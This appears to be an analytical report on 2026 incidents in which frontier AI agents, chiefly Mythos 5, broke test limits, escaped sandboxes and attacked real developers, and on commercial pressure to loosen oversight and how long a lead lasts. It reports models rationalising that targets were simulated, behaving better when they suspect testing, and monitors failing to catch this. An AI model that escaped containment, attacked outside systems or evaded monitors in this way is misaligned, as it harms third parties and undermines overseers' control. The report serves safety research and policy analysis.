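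The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI discovered its incident much faster than Anthropic had discovered its own, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. It also admits that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The boundary between the sandbox and AISI's own systems held, but it was not tested much because no agent tried to break through it.

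Faulty instructions contributed here too, because in some runs they led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. But agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

Anthropic and AISI separately investigated Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic replayed the most serious run without a real connection, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises the results. When replays started from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them. This fell to 13% when researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might suffer. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% if the researchers made clear that the developers were real.

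*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own experiments, in which Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated, and never made the opposite mistake. A merely confused model should make both mistakes at least occasionally. AISI thinks the pattern may indicate motivated reasoning, but says that confirming this would take further experiments and information it lacks about the model's training.

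CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These cases add little to this analysis, but they make it hard to blame the containment failures on one company's methods.

### Why these figures do not give an escape rate

It is tempting to divide the number of bad runs by the number examined.

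| Search or test | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Runs or transcripts examined | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July search | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search | 7 | about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

Anthropic's ratio fell by a factor of about 3,000 between the two searches, even though the company had found one more bad run. The ratio fell because the second search included a great many records from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, not because Claude had become safer. In many of those records, Claude probably had neither a way out nor a reason to look for one. An escape rate would have to count only the runs in which a model had both an open route and a task it could not solve legitimately, and nobody has published that number.

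The runs also differ greatly in length. Anthropic's seven bad runs each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so each had far more chances to go wrong than a short exercise. The runs are also not independent, since four of the seven attacked the same company and some of AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. The count of bad runs is uncertain too, because it depends on how good the search for them was.

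Of these ratios, AISI's 9 in 43 is the closest to a meaningful rate. It measures how often one model misbehaved in one exercise, with the internet open, the filters off and some of the instructions wrong. It does not measure how often the model would escape a closed environment or misbehave for an ordinary customer. None of the ratios can replace the invented monthly risk in the earlier calculation of how small risks add up.

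### What the testers changed

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly suspended its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company has since moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation and added a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

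Outside testers who work with less-restricted versions of Anthropic's unreleased models must now commit to similar practices. Their tests should have no internet access by default, and they should verify this before every test. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, and phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("you do not have internet access"), which may be false.

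AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and revising its test design. AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

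Anthropic checked whether its defences would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The filters on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks, and the safeguards in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. These results are encouraging, although Anthropic designed some of the defences after it knew what they had to catch. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it, like the model itself, accepted the argument that the model's surroundings were simulated.

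### Is better security enough?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos thinks these are mainly failures of ordinary security. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he called the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and saw the same lessons in Anthropic's first three incidents. Anthropic partly agrees. It believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But it also argues that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail, and it cites the difficulty of ensuring this as a reason to support coordinated pacing. Similarly, AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave, and it investigated the models' behaviour as a separate cause.

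One experiment suggests that part of the problem comes from training. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or could have done so. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The company had been trying to remove such environments since before the incidents, but it admits that some slipped through. A stronger sandbox may stop such a model from doing damage during a test, but the model will still have the same tendencies afterward.

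It is hard to tell whether newer models behave better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In replays of the AISI incident, newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0% to 13% of cases. But AISI warned that the newer models' output also more often includes remarks that they are probably being tested, which may be why they behave well. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

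AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The tests were entirely simulated, with another AI model generating everything GPT-6 Astra encountered. This is much safer than an open connection, but it leaves some doubt about how the model would behave if it believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it knows the scenario isn't real.

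The security view is strongest for tests like Anthropic's and AISI's, where closing the connection would probably have been enough. It is weaker for OpenAI's, where the agents escaped a supposedly sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. It is also hard to apply to agents at work, because customers want them connected to the internet and to the customers' own files, so containment depends on filters, monitors and the model's own conduct. Those defences have to keep improving. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December 2026 GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built for testing hacking ability.

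## Why would owners loosen the restrictions themselves?

Nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to reach Hugging Face, but owners also loosen restrictions on purpose because a restricted agent is worth less. They may do so before the system has any chance to break out.

### Tools and agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested running advanced AI in "tool mode". His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows a person the result, whereas an agent goes on to take the action itself. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always build a system that makes the calculation without acting on it.

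Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition would destabilize an arrangement in which AI only gives advice and people act on it. People want results, and advice is only a substitute. The person acting on the advice is also slow. Branwen cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, better software can at most double the program's speed. The owner may eventually prefer an AI agent that is faster or cheaper than the overseer, even if it is worse in many other respects.

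The overseer may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a misplaced click. Chess is a favourable case for his argument, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A person overseeing an agent also judges whether the task is worth doing and who might be hurt by it.

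Branwen's second argument is that agents learn better. Suppose a system has to find the point on a scale where a material breaks, to within one part in a thousand. With randomly chosen tests, it needs roughly a thousand results. If it chooses each test after seeing the last result, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only about ten. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

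That last point is about performance and leaves out the damage an agent may do while learning. The learning argument is also a weaker reason to loosen restrictions than it first seems, because many of the "actions" Branwen lists, such as choosing training examples or thinking longer about a hard problem, take place entirely inside the computer. A developer can allow all of them and still require a person's approval for anything that affects the outside world. The economic argument is stronger, and developers have behaved as it predicts. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, observes that the companies are trying to make their models agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

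### Loosening without a decision

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that competition can produce the same result without anyone intending it. Natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and he thinks it typically favours selfish species over those that are altruistic towards other species. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts a trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the AIs' motives. Its examples include AIs that help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret.

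A small calculation shows how little advantage selection needs. Suppose two versions of an agent differ only in how often they stop for approval. The freer version starts with 10% of users, and each month the ratio of its users to the other version's grows by 10%. After *t* months that ratio is

1.1^*t* / 9.

The two versions have equal shares of users after about 23 months, and the freer one has 90% of users after about 46. This only requires each customer to find the freer version slightly more convenient, even if none of them wants less oversight in general.

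But selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and people control much of this environment. Cattle breeders, for example, selected for docility and got docile cattle. If customers abandoned a product after every serious accident, or a regulator banned it, selection would favour the more cautious version. Hendrycks's argument explains why small advantages add up, but whether caution is an advantage depends on who bears the losses when an agent does harm.

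### The rising price of approval

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each step takes the system nine minutes to complete and a person one minute to approve. Now suppose the system gets faster, but each approval still takes a minute.

| Speed of the system | Machine time | Approval time | Total | Approval's share | Gain in speed from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 min | 100 min | 1,000 min | 10% | 1.1 times |
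| 10 times faster | 90 min | 100 min | 190 min | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 9 min | 100 min | 109 min | 92% | 12 times |

The restriction is the same in every row, but the delay it causes grows from a small share of the task's total time to nearly all of it. So the safety cost *c* in the inequality *c* > *p* × *L* rises each time the system improves. Running many tasks at once keeps the reviewer from sitting idle, but one person can still approve only 60 steps an hour.

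The owner can recover most of the speed without abolishing approval. If a person checks only the five riskiest steps, the fastest system finishes in 14 minutes. This works as long as something reliably identifies those steps.

Step-by-step approval may not be reducing *p* by much anyway. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers worked through coding sessions in which one permission prompt had been replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. They did not know what the study was testing, and only 13.6% refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. People may be more careful with their own computers than in a paid exercise, but the gap is very large. The 11% that auto mode would have missed still matters, because an attacker who finds a command the automatic check lets through can try it on every customer.

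### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code records from when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users had stopped checking each step and instead watched the work, stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, so the figures do not prove that experience changed their habits.

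The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The typical turn stayed around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were giving more freedom to models they already had.

A separate sample covered nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower. Oversight was therefore least common on the most complex tasks, which have the most steps to approve. However, only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible.

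These findings support Branwen's prediction about the direction of change, but they also show that owners keep some human oversight. Users could still intervene, and Anthropic later replaced the prompts with another safeguard. Anthropic's own staff went furthest. Two of them said in July 2026 that almost everyone at the company used auto mode.

### AI systems doing AI research

Owners have an especially strong incentive to remove delays when the product is a better AI system. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The exact level depends on what counts as "leading", but a rise of that size in six months probably reflects a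 real change.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase as of May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The volume of code made human review a bottleneck, which Anthropic explains with Amdahl's law, the principle that the steps that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole process.

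An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter Anthropic's codebase. A test on old changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site, so it is a useful addition to human review but a poor replacement for it. But human review will cost Anthropic more as Claude writes more code.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised by Lorica in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), draws on 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and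 drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

During those weeks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the whole industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic sped up along with its rivals, which is consistent with his asking for everyone to slow down together. But it shows that a chief executive's worries are not enough to slow a company down.

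### Why airlines still carry two pilots

Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may delay adoption of agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there". Such pressure can last for decades without succeeding. Autopilots can fly most of an airline flight, yet US rules still require at least two pilots. Branwen doubts that human pilots make flying safer on balance, since human error now causes most airline accidents, but even an airline that agreed with him could not legally fly without pilots.

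Even costlier restrictions have lasted in medicine and nuclear power. Since 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, US law has required drug companies to prove that a medicine works before selling it, which can delay its release by years. US nuclear plants and the people at their controls need licences. If one plant has a large accident, the owners of the others must help pay the compensation, so each owner has a financial interest in the safety of the other plants. In Germany, public fear helped to close the last reactors in 2023.

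These restrictions last because a regulator can stop the business before anyone is hurt, accidents are hard to hide, and competitors are bound by the same rules, so a company that obeys them doesn't fall behind. But they loosen when delay visibly harms people. In 1992, after years of protest by people with AIDS, US regulators created a faster route to approval for drugs against serious diseases.

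The comparison with AI is weakest on cost, because a second pilot takes up a fairly steady share of an airline's budget, while the cost of approving every step an agent takes rises as the agent gets faster. Electronic trading is a closer parallel. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes because of a faulty program, too quickly for staff to work out what was wrong. US rules require brokers to use automatic controls that block orders above preset limits, but do not require a person to approve each trade. Owners have much less reason to remove a restriction that works at machine speed.

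Few of the conditions that protect restrictions in these industries hold for frontier developers. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, which is nearly the opposite of licensing. Liability gives some protection against ordinary harms, since injured customers can sue, but it works badly for catastrophes because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If a disaster would cost the world $100 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, then *L* is at most 1% of the harm. Public fear could drive away a developer's customers, but only if the public learns what happened, and even Anthropic was slow to notice attacks by its own models.

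### Systems that never leave the company

Protection is weakest for systems that a developer uses only internally. Regulators who check products before sale don't review them, there are no customers who could leave if something goes wrong, and outsiders seldom see the failures. Yet these systems are often the company's most capable models, and they work close to its code and model weights. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

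The developer has selfish reasons to be cautious, since a rogue agent would probably damage the company's own systems first. Its employees can also see what outsiders cannot, and some are willing to speak up, as the July statement on pacing showed. But these pressures work best against dangers that people inside the company already recognise. They do less to stop restrictions from being loosened gradually when each step saves time and nothing visibly goes wrong.

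A developer can also set its own warning threshold and then judge whether its models have crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A nuclear regulator with a similar doubt could shut down a reactor. METR could only publish its opinion, after Anthropic had used its right to redact.

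Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk staff's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators could see the company loosen a restriction, but unless they also gain the power to stop it, the company will still decide whether to tighten the restriction again.

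## How long does a lead last, and what can a careful developer do with it?

A developer's restrictions protect the public only until others build the same capability without restrictions, unless the developer uses its lead to make the world harder to harm.

### Yudkowsky's time limit

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that humanity cannot simply decide not to build it, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would delay the danger, but weaker and weaker groups would still gain the means unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

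The length of the delay depends on how fast the price of a given capability falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Suppose a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today. At that pace it would cost $125 million after two years and about $5.5 million after five, even if chips got no cheaper. The halving time could be from 5 to 14 months, and at the slow end the five-year price would be about $51 million, which many companies and most governments could still afford.

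Individual models show a similar fall. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 on its general capability index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released five months later, scores 148. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing power to train as GPT-5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion of *AGI Ruin* that the time-limit argument "is just answering a particular bad plan". The argument does not rule out other plans. Ten years of joint restraint might be enough to learn how to build a safe system, and Yudkowsky presents the limit as a deadline for doing so. But if he is right about the falling cost, restraint by the leaders cannot be enough on its own.

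### How far behind are the followers?

Evaluators usually measure a lag by taking a follower's new model and finding the earliest leading model that performs as well. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so how far open models trail closed ones is also a fair guide to how far China trails the United States. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, and its British counterpart AISI both examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap more generally, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is the latest comparison.

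| Evaluator | Follower | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights published November 2026 | Long simulated attacks | 5 months |

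These estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not. Measuring from release dates can also miss part of the leader's advantage, because a company may use a model internally for weeks or months before anyone outside can test it.

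But even the longest of these estimates is much shorter than Yudkowsky's two years. None of the models involved can destroy the world, so the estimates don't test his prediction directly, but they suggest that a developer should plan for a lead of months.

Models that trail the frontier can also cost less to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less capable. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A capability that begins with a few large companies can therefore reach small groups, and later individuals, without their having to train a model.

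### Copying and theft

A follower can save time through distillation, which means sending the leader's model many questions and training its own model on the answers. In 2023 Stanford researchers used this method to build Alpaca, a small assistant, from 52,000 examples that cost less than $500 to generate with an OpenAI model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that such imitations picked up a stronger model's style but little of its underlying ability.

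Distillation on a much larger scale may help followers more. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It is hard to tell how much of their progress came from this. If much of it did, a developer can lengthen its lead by limiting access to a short list of trusted customers, since rivals then have fewer answers to copy. In that case, followers might also slow down if the leader stopped producing better models for them to learn from.

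Theft of the weights is worse, since it ends the lead at once. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights in the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They thought AI companies could not yet defend themselves against a determined effort by the most capable states, and would need government help. If the chance of theft were 2% a month (an invented figure), a six-month lead would have about an 11% chance of ending early.

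### Can chip controls lengthen a lead?

Governments can slow followers by limiting their access to computing power. US export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

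The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. If each release starts a fixed number of months behind the frontier, Moonshot's best model falls further behind until the next one appears. This adds three months to its average lag when releases are six months apart, and six months when they are a year apart. By this rough calculation, the rule would lengthen the average American lead over Moonshot by about three months, or more if a lack of computing power also made each new model weaker.

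That estimate assumes that Moonshot finds no other chips and that the US refuses the licences. The rule has no effect on models that people have already downloaded, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month. It also does not slow other American companies, which are often the leader's closest rivals.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example of a developer trying to use a lead. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company had no plans to release the model generally. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found thousands of serious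 flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A week later Anthropic released the filtered Fable 5 to the public and limited the less restricted version, Mythos 5, to selected users.

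On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from both models, and Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company argued that the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If so, the order protected very little, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this argument.

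Two weeks later, the government cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government (MeriTalk). Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). A government can evidently restrict a model within hours, but this one came under pressure to reverse its decision almost as soon as customers lost a product they were using.

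Anthropic later found a way to widen access without letting more people control the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run Mythos 5 in the background. A customer can receive a suggested repair for its own code, but can't ask the model to write an attack. This also gives anyone trying to copy the model much less material to use. On 6 October Anthropic split its separate programme for security professionals into three access tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

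### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Some partners repaired theirs quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. No public total of the partners' repairs exists, so outsiders can't work out what share of the 10,000 they fixed.

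Anthropic publishes better records for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and use. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) provides the May figures for reports and repairs, and Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) provides the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
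| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150. Reported but unfixed flaws roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At about 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear this backlog, even with no new reports. Some reports are mistaken or concern flaws that maintainers see no need to fix, and Anthropic probably misses some repairs. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the company removed many duplicates before the November count. The comparison is therefore rough, but the backlog is clearly large.

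Human work limits how quickly flaws are repaired. Outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them, and the maintainers, often volunteers, then have to write a repair that doesn't break anything. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code were quicker. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

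The danger may also be smaller than the totals suggest. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but he based his criticism on Anthropic's published records. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them about the problem.

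A repair protects users only once they install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So defenders have to both write and distribute repairs faster.

### When the others caught up

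OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement, and it nearly matched Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated attack. Other comparisons, including Epoch AI's, gave Anthropic a longer lead. In September the consulting firm Booz Allen scored 18 American and Chinese models on hacking. Claude Mythos scored 80 points, against 49 for Grok-4.5 and 46 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS (*最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力*, 2026). Booz Allen expected most of the other models to match Mythos within six months. It also found that a much weaker Claude model, which scored 13 by itself, performed comparably to Mythos when connected to software that managed the attack. Attackers may therefore not need to wait for a better model.

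In November, seven months after the Glasswing announcement, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In AISI's tests on three new simulated networks, it became the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5, though neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. Moonshot released its model less than six months after that prediction.

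Limiting access therefore gave defenders roughly seven months before anyone could download a comparable model, and perhaps only weeks before another company sold one that came close. The restriction kept outsiders away from Anthropic's own model fairly well, but it could not stop others from building their own and may have encouraged some of them. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. But Zhou sells security products, and Chinese developers already had strong reasons to catch up, so the restriction probably added little to their motivation.

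The months still helped the organisations that repaired their software. Without Glasswing, they would have started looking for these flaws with weaker tools, or at the same time as the attackers. But in many open-source projects, the flaws were still unfixed when the lead ended.

### Can a restricted system stop an unrestricted one?

Repairing software makes one kind of attack harder, but Yudkowsky thinks that surviving the time limit will take something far more drastic, which he calls a "pivotal act". The leading developer would use its AI for one very large task that prevents anyone else from building a system that destroys the world. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI. He says he does not advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would require.

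Yudkowsky also argues that no weak system could perform a pivotal act. An AI that is safe only because it can do very little cannot stop a rival from building a stronger one six months later, and any AI powerful enough to stop every rival is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if its goals are wrong. A developer would therefore have to work out how to give an AI good goals before relying on it for protection, and restricting the AI would not be an adequate substitute.

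Yudkowsky's evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none, and that he sees no reason why one should exist. This is far from proof, and he also assumes that the AI must provide the protection alone. Governments can already restrict chips without a superhuman system, as the November rule did, and a modest AI could help them track chips or inspect data centres. Yudkowsky would probably answer that some developers would evade such measures, and that one is enough to cause a disaster.

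Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, objected to this approach in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argued that a company planning to shut down every rival by force gives outsiders good reason to fear it. They may then race harder, refuse to cooperate or try to stop the company first. Critch thought the plan would also damage trust inside the company, since staff would know that a few colleagues might soon take control of the world's technology. He preferred that developers demonstrate the danger and leave any use of force to legitimate public institutions.

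This objection is strongest before anyone has the capability, when a stated plan can still change how rivals behave. It does not show that public institutions would act in time. But Yudkowsky's plan also requires one developer to be both ahead and right about its AI's goals, and if the developer is wrong about them, everyone suffers the consequences.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, considered a less aggressive possibility in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most of what people can. Suppose a careful group builds a controllable AGI, and a careless group later builds one that escapes. Byrnes doubted that the controllable AGI could reliably protect the world from the escaped one, even with a head start.

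One of his reasons is that destruction is often easier than defence. An escaped system could threaten to release a disease or attack the power grid, and it might accept damage that people would not. Unlike the escaped system, the careful group's system would also have to obey the law, respect property, and wait for approval from people who might not fully trust it. It could protect a stranger's computer only if the owner agreed. Loosening these restrictions would make it a better defender but also a greater danger if its makers had misjudged it.

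Repairing most of a network's flaws protects it much better if an intruder needs several flaws than if any one is enough. Suppose defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws that a new model can find, and that the repairs are spread at random. If an intruder can enter through any one of ten flaws, the chance that at least one is still open is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the intruder needs three particular flaws, one after another, the chance that all three are still open is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Byrnes's pessimism fits the first network much better than the second. Defenders can often make a network more like the second by adding barriers that don't depend on finding every flaw.

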